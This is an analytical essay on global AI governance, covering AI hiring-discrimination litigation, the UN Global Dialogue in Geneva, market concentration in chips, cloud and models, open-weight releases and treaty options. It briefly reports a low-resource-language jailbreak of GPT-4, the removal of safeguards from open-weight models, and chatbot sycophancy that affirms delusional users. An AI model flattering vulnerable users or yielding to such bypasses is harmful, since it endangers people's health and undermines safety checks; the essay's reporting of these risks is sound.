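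That order shows how little an applicant can find out alone. Mobley knew which employers had rejected him, but not which features each had activated or how those features had assessed his application. Only Workday and its customers had those records, and he needed years of litigation to get access to them. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that it did. To prove discrimination, the plaintiffs will need data on how the tools treated different age groups, and Workday may answer that the differences come from each employer's settings. If so, the court will face the problem of many hands again, because it will have to separate the developer's contribution from the deployers'.

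The agency theory depends on the employer having delegated a decision, so a vendor can weaken a claim based on it by insisting that its program only advises. To test this, a court should look at how often employers departed from the advice.

### What civil society asked for in Geneva

Lawyers and campaigners at the Global Dialogue's session on human rights wanted the law to do much of this before anyone has to sue. Tech Global Institute, a policy group that works on technology in poorer countries, complained that a decade of voluntary commitments had not worked. It asked for companies to be held liable along "the multi-actor chains" through which they build and deploy AI, and for affected people to have a remedy wherever they live. It also wanted developers to disclose the origin of training data and to publish failure rates by language, gender, disability, region and skin tone. Mobley and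 the employers could have learned a good deal from such figures before the first application.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked for a right to a remedy and for laws that name an accountable actor for any decision that involves AI. Access Now (2026), a digital rights organisation, called for robust oversight of automated systems and binding legal standards on AI and surveillance technology. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi, asked how people can prove harm without access to the model, and suggested making companies show that their systems caused none. The EU's new rules on presumptions shift part of this burden to companies. Shifting all of it would be hard on a small developer, who can rarely prove that something never happened, so it makes most sense for high-risk uses where the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

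Dad's main demand was that companies have the same duties in every market. She said they assess risks properly where the law compels them, mostly in the EU, and then sell the same system elsewhere without an equivalent check. She also wanted a new assessment whenever a system's abilities change materially.

Many speakers worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because they lengthen the chain of responsibility. An executive of the Korean telecoms company KT warned that agents from different companies may work together even though each company defines risk differently. When the organisers asked the audience in a poll who should answer for what agents do, the audience most often chose the companies that develop the models, followed by the public authorities that allow the systems and then the organisations that deploy them.

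Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's minister for digital affairs, made the most practical proposal. She described a state platform that handles 52 million administrative transactions a day. The exact cause of a problem there is very hard to find. According to the United Nations transcript, she wanted three obligations: documentation of which agent does what and when, an identifiable human in charge of any matter that affects people's rights, and redress quick enough to keep up with the machines. She also proposed mapping a chain of agents as a graph of causes, to show which rights apply at each point and where nothing protects them. An investigator might use the graph to find where an error began. But a single official can't follow 52 million transactions a day, and would therefore need the power to suspend a whole category of decisions as soon as the errors formed a pattern.

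## Countering the concentration of AI in a few companies

Concentration can make harm from AI worse, for example when an official has the power to suspend a faulty system but doesn't dare to because nobody else sells a replacement. According to de Carvalho, Balestrero wrote that concentrating technology in "a few powerful corporations" could greatly amplify its negative impact, particularly where ethical frameworks and capable institutions are lacking. This implies that the same degree of concentration should do more damage in a country with weak regulators than in one with strong regulators, which researchers could check.

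Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good borrowers. If their lending programs make independent mistakes, all five banks refuse only about one good borrower in 100,000. If they all buy the same program and use it in the same way, all five refuse one in ten. Each bank makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but when the program is shared, the people one bank wrongly refuses can't get a loan from the other four. Even separate programs often learn from similar data, so the difference would be smaller in practice. A capable regulator could make the vendor fix the shared program for all five banks at once, but in a country without such a regulator, those borrowers might never get a loan.

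Concentration can give companies market power, political influence and a hold over countries that depend on them. Different evidence bears on each:

- Market power is the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. Researchers can look at prices adjusted for quality, the cost of switching and how often newcomers win customers.
- Political influence is the ability to shape the rules. The evidence includes lobbying budgets, changes to draft laws after meetings with companies, and how far regulators rely on companies' own tests.
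- Dependence is a matter of what would happen if a supplier cut a country off. A government can work out how long its hospitals and ministries could keep running, and what a replacement would cost.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. In an invented market where four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the calculation is:

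40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal companies scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. If a court split the largest company into two equal halves, its 1,600 points would become 400 + 400 and the index would fall to 2,200. Courts rarely order such a split, and the market would still be highly concentrated after it. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' market shares, so a merger of the two smallest companies would add 400 points.

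### From chips to applications

The index depends heavily on what counts as the market. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares chip designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. That gives Nvidia 65.5 per cent and an index of about 4,800. But Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and without them Nvidia's share is 89 per cent and the index is about 8,000. Both figures cover only chip designers, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of these designs except Huawei's.

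Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. Even with these shares, the index for chip ownership is probably below 1,800. Google accounts for 625 points, and the other four could add at most about 1,070, since none of them owns more than Google.

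Most developers rent their computing power, so the cloud market matters more to them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) that three providers had 74 per cent of the world cloud market in 2023. That gives a concentration index of at least 1,825, however the three divided their share. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took roughly 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud services.

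Models are the most competitive layer. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It also found that the group of developers offering the best performance available at a given price grew from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically stays in that group for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, which is good evidence that developers can't yet charge what they like. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

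The competition may not last, because the leading developers are taking a growing share of the computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Together with Meta and xAI, they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent of the total between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast.

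OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their computing power, partly from companies that sell competing models. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic and competes with it. The OECD warns that companies active at several layers of the AI supply chain can favour their own products and make it expensive for users to leave.

Data on concentration are poorest for AI applications. UNCTAD's *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk*, from the UN's trade and development body, reports that the five largest digital multinationals raised their share of sales from 21 per cent in 2017 to 48 per cent in 2025. Those sales include online shopping and advertising as well as AI. Researchers could measure concentration better by choosing one task, such as tutoring or drafting contracts, counting each product's users, and recording which product came preinstalled.

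| Layer | What to count | Recent figure | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Computing power shipped | Nvidia 65.5% (late 2025) | About 4,800 |
| Ownership of computing power | Chips, weighted by power | Five companies 71% (end of 2025) | Probably below 1,800 |
| Cloud services | Customers' spending | Three companies 74% (2023) | At least 1,825 |
| Leading models | Spending or use | Eight developers offer the best value (2026) | No reliable shares |
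| Applications | Users for each task | Five digital companies 48% of sales (2025) | No shares for AI alone |

UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) reports another UNCTAD figure. It says that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's private spending on research and development. This is limited evidence that AI is concentrated in a few companies, because the figure covers 100 companies and includes research outside AI.

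### Political influence and dependence

Market shares don't measure political influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that follows lobbying in Brussels, reported in October 2025 that technology companies were spending a record €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. That figure doesn't show how often the lobbying succeeds. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes a less visible route to influence, in which small states may negotiate with firms whose "technical advantages translate into political influence". For instance, a ministry with no engineers may have to ask the company it regulates whether a proposed rule is feasible.

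The evidence of dependence is stronger. According to ITU figures cited by Camelli and de Mooij, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres. The OECD notes that these countries can still become more productive by using foreign AI. But they are exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls, and they earn little of the profit from developing it. New investment is not closing the gap. Recent growth in investment, much of it in AI infrastructure, went to a limited number of countries and favoured the richer ones, according to an UNCTAD finding reported by Third World Network.

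The countries that depend most on these companies also have the weakest institutions for governing AI. According to UNCTAD, two thirds of developed countries had a national AI strategy by 2023, compared with 30 per cent of developing countries and 12 per cent of the least developed. These figures overstate institutional capacity, because a government can publish a strategy without hiring any inspectors. The pattern fits Balestrero's warning about missing institutions, but nobody has shown that concentration does more harm in countries where institutions are weaker.

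### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and make companies open their systems to rivals. The OECD also wants them to examine partnerships, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer through investment and computing contracts without buying it. This approach leaves the technology in private hands and lets customers choose, so a government doesn't have to guess which product is best. UNCTAD counted 153 interventions in digital markets in 2024, up from 14 in 2020. Africa and Latin America lag because their authorities lack staff and data.

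Antitrust cases can be slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and the judge ruled on remedies only in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but restricted exclusive contracts, including those for its AI app, Gemini. The OECD sees a risk in moving early too, because hasty rules may discourage innovation.

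More competition could also make companies cut back on safety tests to release products sooner. A government can limit this by imposing the same tests on every competitor. It can do less about where the companies are based. Only a few governments could realistically break up an American or Chinese company, and the countries that depend most on these companies lack that power.

### Publicly owned computing power

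A government can also buy computers and share them among universities, hospitals and small companies. Camelli and de Mooij propose an international version, with regional centres, shared computing power, datasets in many languages and a voluntary fund. Scoop's *AI's $4.8 Trillion Future* reports that UNCTAD has called for a shared global facility. Such a facility could serve people whom companies neglect, such as speakers of languages that current models handle badly.

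A public computing facility could not match the leading developers. JUPITER, a European supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of that year. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD. Forecasts for 2026 put the figure at $660 billion. A public facility would also probably buy its chips from Nvidia, which would strengthen the most concentrated layer of the AI industry. And a government that controls access to the facility can favour its friends.

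Independent testing is a more realistic use. Researchers need far less computing power to examine a model than to train one, and a regulator with its own computers doesn't have to rely on the developer's test results.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and adapt the model, and the developer can't cut off a copy someone has already downloaded. The OECD credits this openness with lowering the cost of entering the market and putting downward pressure on prices.

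These "open-weight" models trail the best closed ones only slightly. In May 2026 Epoch AI described models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality" and thought demand for them might be surging.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, although Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. This suggests that developers can make good models without owning a large share of the chips, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the ownership figures.

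If a country that now buys everything from American companies adopts a Chinese open-weight model, it becomes less dependent overall, but some of its remaining dependence shifts to China. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off a model on a ministry's own computers. But the ministry still needs chips to run it and relies on the developer for the next version. It also takes on the developer's choices about what the model will say, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's censorship rules. A ministry whose engineers know how to retrain the model can change some of what it says.

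The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them after publication. A company that runs a closed model can block a criminal's account or correct a dangerous fault for every user overnight. With an open-weight model, the criminal can keep the faulty version and train away its safeguards. The same permanence protects the ministry from being cut off, so no licence or technical fix is likely to preserve all of the benefit and remove all of the danger.

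Supporters of open weights reply that most models add little to what criminals can already do, and that thieves can steal closed ones. This argument is reasonable for a model that is good at translation, but much less so for one that can find serious flaws in power station software. Developers could test each model before release and withhold the weights only if it has dangerous abilities. But open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, so withholding one may only delay the danger until another developer publishes something similar, though the delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing software.

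### Technology transfer and training

The Holy See prefers to build up poorer countries' own capacity. On 12 October 2026 Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, its Permanent Observer in New York, addressed the General Assembly committee on economic questions. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for international cooperation to bridge digital divide* reports that he called it "vital to increase international cooperation, including capacity-building and technology transfer". He said that 2.2 billion people still have no internet connection and warned that AI could create a new divide. The Holy See (2026) made much the same request in April, when it said technology cannot serve the common good if only "a privileged few" benefit.

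El-Kassis's quoted remarks concern the gap between countries, but the remedy is also relevant to the power of companies. Local engineers can adapt a downloaded model, and trained officials can tell when a vendor is exaggerating. Without these people, a country gains little from free model weights or a share in a public supercomputer. Training inspectors and judges would also help fill the institutional gap that Balestrero described.

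Such programmes commonly fail because trained engineers leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Companies that offer free courses also usually teach their own products, which can deepen the dependence. Checking whether local staff can run the system, repair it and replace it with another supplier's a year after the donors leave is a better test than counting certificates, which won't reveal either problem.

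### Whether a few companies are easier to supervise

Some people would rather keep AI concentrated, because a regulator can inspect five companies more thoroughly than five thousand. The argument has some force, since the largest data centres are hard to hide, their owners can afford safety teams, and a correction to one widely used model reaches all its users.

But finding a company is easier than controlling it. In 2008 governments knew which banks mattered most, yet they rescued many because they could not let them fail. A regulator would face the same difficulty with an AI company that every hospital relied on, because nobody would believe a threat to close it. The companies' home governments can also inspect them much more easily than anyone else can. So concentration may help a strong regulator in Washington or Beijing but still leave a health ministry in a poorer country with nobody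 to turn to for help.

### Economic power at the Global Dialogue

Concentration received less attention in Geneva than this would justify. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, argue that neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel's report directly addressed the economic structures behind many of AI's harms. Both acknowledged that AI development is concentrated but seldom established who was responsible. Aneja and Gupta concede that the subject came up clearly in the Panel's report and in some side events.

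They also object to the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself, which a careless reader could take from the Holy See's October request. If a donor gives an understaffed ministry a program that detects benefit fraud, and nobody there can check the cases it flags, poor families may end up worse off. The April statement partly answers this objection by saying that AI should always serve human flourishing, but a government would still have to turn that principle into a reason to refuse a gift.

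Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They recognise that it can't impose either, and the United States, home to the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, stayed away. They also suggest that the Dialogue give governments practical tools such as procurement standards, which would be easier to do. A standard contract could require a supplier to hand over a ministry's data in a usable format and keep the service running for a year after either side ends the agreement. Suppliers would find these terms harder to refuse if ten small countries insisted on them together.

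## Agreeing common rules between states

If ten small countries insist on the same contract, they have made a common rule without a treaty or a UN vote. Balestrero's demand leaves room for such arrangements, because he wanted common frameworks that respect the different levels of the global community. De Carvalho doesn't quote him on which level should do what, but Balestrero was almost certainly alluding to subsidiarity, the principle Catholic social teaching uses to decide this.

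### Which level should do what

Pope Pius XI gave the principle of subsidiarity its classic form in the encyclical *Quadragesimo anno* (1931), when the Soviet and Italian governments were taking over independent unions and associations. He called it an injustice for a larger body to take over what a smaller one can do for itself. The larger body also has a duty to help when the smaller one can't cope, and the name comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help.

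John XXIII applied the principle to the whole world in *Pacem in terris* (1963). He wanted a worldwide public authority to handle problems too big for any one country without replacing national governments. The EU's founding treaty contains a secular version. Outside the fields reserved to it, the EU may act only where member states can't achieve an aim well enough themselves and the EU could do better because of the scale or effects of the action.

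The need for common AI rules between states depends largely on how far the harm can spread. A bad program for allocating school places harms only the city that bought it, and the city council knows its schools better than an international body does. But if a developer releases a model that helps people build a biological weapon, the country that allowed the release can't contain the consequences within its borders.

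| Level | Tasks it could do adequately | What it would need help with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | Choosing programs for schools and housing, telling residents where it uses them, hearing complaints | Examining the developer |
| State | Compensation, discrimination law, inspecting banks and hospitals | Reaching developers with no business in the country |
| Region | Common product rules, shared test laboratories, joint purchasing | Models that developers release elsewhere |
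| UN | Shared evidence, common test methods, help for countries without inspectors, a treaty on autonomous weapons | Enforcing anything against a powerful member |

Cities can act without waiting for a national law. Amsterdam and Helsinki, for example, have published registers of the algorithms they use since 2020. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker on Latin America told the Dialogue that technological sovereignty is "not about doing everything alone" and recommended combining national abilities with regional coordination.

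A panellist who works with AI companies proposed a similar division in the same session, with one standard for evaluating models and different rules for deploying them, because risks vary by country and industry. This is sensible, though evaluation also needs some local work. In 2023 researchers at Brown University showed that GPT-4 would often answer harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English, a problem that an international test written only in English would have missed.

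Testing the most capable models is the hardest task to assign to a level of government. Most of their developers are American, so the United States could arguably do it alone, and a strict reading of subsidiarity would then leave it to the United States. But people everywhere would depend on tests that their own governments could not check. If the United States tested badly or not at all, a higher body ought to step in, but the UN can't do so without American consent. A government may also misuse subsidiarity to keep outsiders away from its own failures, though the principle protects the smaller body only while it does the job adequately.

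### How speeches become a summary

The Global Dialogue can't assign any of these tasks, but its organisers designed a process for combining thousands of separate contributions into one text. Consultations ran for six months beforehand and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Aneja and Gupta add that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

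Speakers then discussed the themes in the four clusters. According to the programme that the United Nations published with the transcripts, these discussions were meant to produce practical insights and "possible priority actions" for the co-chairs to consider. The co-chairs wrote their summary over the summer and published it on 8 September 2026. Their successors can use it to plan the next session.

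A proposal can drop out at any of these stages. It is most likely to survive if several delegations repeat it, because the co-chairs were looking for convergence. Delegations of any size can submit an unusual idea on the same terms, but none can insist on it at the end.

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to give top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills, computers and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The co-chairs therefore had to choose between the priorities of most submissions and those of governments, the only group that can vote in the General Assembly.

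### Who came

The highest attendance figure is nearly twice the lowest. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 people, 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations.

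The higher figures may include people who registered but never came, or who attended only side events. The figures CADE gives with the summary are the best to use, and the UN's own website also gives the number of countries as 163. At least 30 of the UN's 193 members therefore sent no delegation. Secretary-General Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were taking part, but that number fits the countries invited better than those that attended.

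### What the Scientific Panel found

The Scientific Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its 40 members completed their preliminary report in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. That is very little time to assess a field this large.

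The Panel's central argument, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, is that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The clearest example is the Panel's finding that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If that pace held, agents would handle tasks about three to six times as large by the time the Dialogue met again, ten months later. A government that waited for each annual report would always be regulating systems much weaker than the current ones.

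The Panel also documented links between severe mental health harm and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot may agree with a delusional user's beliefs, for example. This harm can occur without a technical failure or a malicious user, and a test that only checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests won't detect it.

The Panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power isn't directly comparable, because it counts chips across the whole industry by owner, whereas the Panel's figure covers only the largest machines and counts them by country. The Panel also argued that the gap between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI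 develops, as well as unequal access to it; widespread access to chatbots doesn't by itself give a country a say in how they behave.

The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence. That is a reasonable way to keep the trust of governments that disagree with one another, but it left the choice of remedies to the Dialogue, which has no power to adopt any.

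### Guterres's common baselines

Guterres was more willing to say what should happen. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", meaning minimum requirements for the most capable models, and for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Without them, he argued, countries would have incompatible rules that raised costs and protected no one.

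Suppose two countries each test whether an AI model helps untrained people produce a dangerous virus. One gives its volunteers an afternoon with the model and leaves the safeguards on, while the other gives them a month and turns the safeguards off. Both report "low risk", but only the second result suggests that the risk would stay low if a criminal got around the safeguards. A common baseline would have to specify the task, the test conditions, the score that counts as too dangerous and who checks the developer's result.

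Experts could settle the first three much as they write other technical standards. Checking the result is harder, because an outside tester needs access to the model before release. Tanner and colleagues describe an American executive order of 2 June 2026 under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of such access. The arrangement is voluntary, the order rules out any licensing requirement, and the process for deciding which models it covers is classified. If a baseline relied on this access, other governments would have to trust results they could not examine.

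Guterres also proposed a child safety pledge, which would require companies to test any system that children can access and to connect a child in distress with a person. He promised to present the General Assembly with recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries. More than 20 states had already nominated centres for a network to share training and expertise.

### The Co-Chairs' Summary beside the statement

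The summary runs to 18 pages. In it, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds significant promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
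3. Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the AI life cycle, and in particular the protection of children.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so states need stronger cooperation and approaches that work together, with the UN as a place to meet.

These areas match Balestrero's general aims better than his specific demands.

| Balestrero's statement | Closest point in the four areas | Match |
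| --- | --- | --- |
| Common frameworks | Cooperation and interoperable approaches | Close |
| Respect for different levels | Complementarity among existing initiatives | Partial |
| Human dignity | Human rights throughout the life cycle | Partial |
| Responsibility traced from developers to deployers | Life cycle mentioned, nobody named as responsible | Weak |
| Power of a few corporations | Gaps between countries | Weak |
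| Human oversight of every critical choice | – | None |
| Only persons can be full moral causes | – | None |

The co-chairs did not name human oversight among the main points of convergence, although delegations discussed it. This is the most surprising omission, because one cluster had it as a main subject and Guterres had told the opening session that in high-stakes decisions "machines can inform, but humans must decide and answer".

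The difference over corporate power matters more than it appears from the table. The co-chairs described unequal computing power as a gap between countries. A government could narrow that gap by buying more services from the same few companies that worry Balestrero, which would increase his concern. The co-chairs also gave prominence to children and capacity-building, neither of which appears in the quoted parts of his statement.

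Balestrero may have had nothing to do with the points on which the two texts agree. Accountability and human oversight were already in the Dialogue's mandate. Guterres had warned about power in "a handful of companies" the day before, and the organisers' opening video had already included the point that no country can manage AI alone. Showing his influence would require more distinctive evidence, such as a draft that changed after the co-chairs received his text, or a phrase that only he had used. His most distinctive point, about moral causality, is missing from the four areas.

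Other contributors did no better with their specific requests. None of the four areas contains a prohibition, although CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* reports that civil society groups asked the co-chairs for outright bans, for example on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological threats worse.

### Where the main powers stand

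#### The United States

The United States has moved from tolerating the UN process to opposing much of it. It let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. A month later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI in the Security Council debate where Archbishop Gallagher asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

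The United States stayed away from Geneva at the political level but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States also cooperates with governments it chooses. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU and El Salvador, whose ambassador was then co-chairing the Dialogue. So the American objection is mainly to rules from a body where every state has an equal voice.

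#### China

China supports the UN process but is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Experts at a Brookings meeting described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, since it had no Western signatories and few African ones. They thought China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

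Chinese state media also made the Geneva meeting sound more decisive than it was. On 8 July Xinhua reported that the Dialogue "has called for" an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance. But the participants had adopted no text and the co-chairs had not yet written theirs, so the call came from individual speakers.

#### The EU

The EU wants common rules based on human rights and evidence. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, told the Dialogue that the world needs a credible, independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has more credibility on this than most because it has passed a binding AI law, but it weakened its example the same week by postponing the law's duties for high-risk systems.

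#### Developing countries

Many developing countries put access to AI first. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The analysis concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments, and that universal access to AI is the only shared theme that could produce commitments.

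The divide only partly follows national wealth, since Uruguay mentioned human rights and Japan did not. Counting words in a short speech also only roughly measures a government's position. Japan, for example, had signed a European treaty on AI and human rights in February 2025.

Developing countries have good reason to want funded promises. South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from a research body set up by developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments that states have already made. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public spending on AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

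### Whether an unnegotiated summary matters

Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, points out that the summary carries less political weight because states did not negotiate it. Two ambassadors wrote it on their own responsibility, so it is hard to shame a minister for ignoring it.

The main argument for the Dialogue is that it is open to everyone. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* reported that 118 countries were party to none of seven leading international AI initiatives. Those countries will still be affected by AI systems shaped by other governments' rules. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the UN's advantage is bringing all states together on formally equal terms. De Mooij concedes that this also makes agreement harder, because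 states tend to settle for the lowest common denominator.

Because the co-chairs did not have to negotiate the summary, they could list human rights as an area of convergence even though the largest bloc had not mentioned them in its statement. If every state had needed to approve the text, some government might have demanded weaker wording. An unnegotiated summary can therefore be more ambitious than a negotiated one, but states can more easily ignore it. It is useful as a draft agenda, and it would become important if states later adopted parts of it.

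At the Brookings meeting, one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions rather than creating new ones. The UN first needs to coordinate its own bodies better. Officials told the Dialogue that only 87 of the 623 AI capacity-building initiatives they had counted across the UN system, or 14 per cent, involved more than one UN body. A health ministry that wants help may have to search through separate programmes at dozens of agencies. The officials presented an online hub meant to bring these initiatives together, a modest step that would be useful to countries that lack staff.

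### Binding alternatives

The treaty that Japan signed is the Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. States outside Europe may join the treaty. It contains much of what Balestrero asked for that is missing from the four areas of convergence, including duties on oversight, accountability and human dignity, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It also requires governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

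The Convention binds public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the Convention's duties directly or address the risks by other suitable means, so a state could do very little about a bank's lending program. The Convention doesn't cover national defence, so it can't meet the Holy See's demand on autonomous weapons. No court or inspectorate enforces the Convention, but the parties would review progress at a conference.

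The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not done so by the end of 2025. Signing shows that a government intends to consider joining, but only ratification binds it. The United States signed under President Biden, and its later hostility to global governance makes ratification unlikely. The Holy See took part in the negotiations but was not among the first signatories. Although it runs few AI systems itself, joining would be a simple way to support the binding rules it has asked others to accept.

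A new UN treaty could include more countries, but states would need years to write it. The General Assembly began the process for a convention on cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to take effect. On the same schedule, many generations of AI models would come out before an AI treaty was finished, so the treaty would have to set general duties and leave the technical details to a body that could update them. The two countries with most of the computing power could also refuse to join.

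Regional law works faster and has enforceable penalties. The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells a prohibited system in Europe because the developer wants access to European customers. Smaller or poorer regions have less leverage because access to their markets is worth less to developers. Their most practical option may be to adopt a common standard that a larger market already enforces, but they would then be following rules they had no part in making, which is the complaint that led to the Dialogue.

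### The New York session

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have a harder task than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

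Two ambassadors in Geneva could decide for themselves where views converged, but common understandings require governments to agree. The first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, which covers nearly everything a negotiator would want to settle. Governments should find it easy to agree on a vague text about cooperation. A commitment to common tests for the most capable models would be far more useful, but the US government would probably resist it.

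Child safety is probably the best candidate for a specific agreement. De Mooij writes that it stood out among the themes of the first summary. The G7 leaders, including the American president, also called in June 2026 for systems designed to be safe for children. A common understanding on child safety could set a precedent for independent testing, because a regulator needs much of the same access and expertise to check a chatbot for children as for all users. Funding for poorer countries is the other likely subject, although states would find it much harder to agree on who pays than on the need for money.

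The Scientific Panel will present its next annual report in New York, after shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance methods work. The governance brief could help governments most, because delegates could use evidence on which rules have reduced harm to compare remedies without asking the scientists to choose one.

The Dialogue's next session may also be its last. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that the General Assembly gave the Panel three years but currently requires the Dialogue to meet only once more. If governments don't renew the Dialogue, it could end while the Panel is still producing evidence for it.
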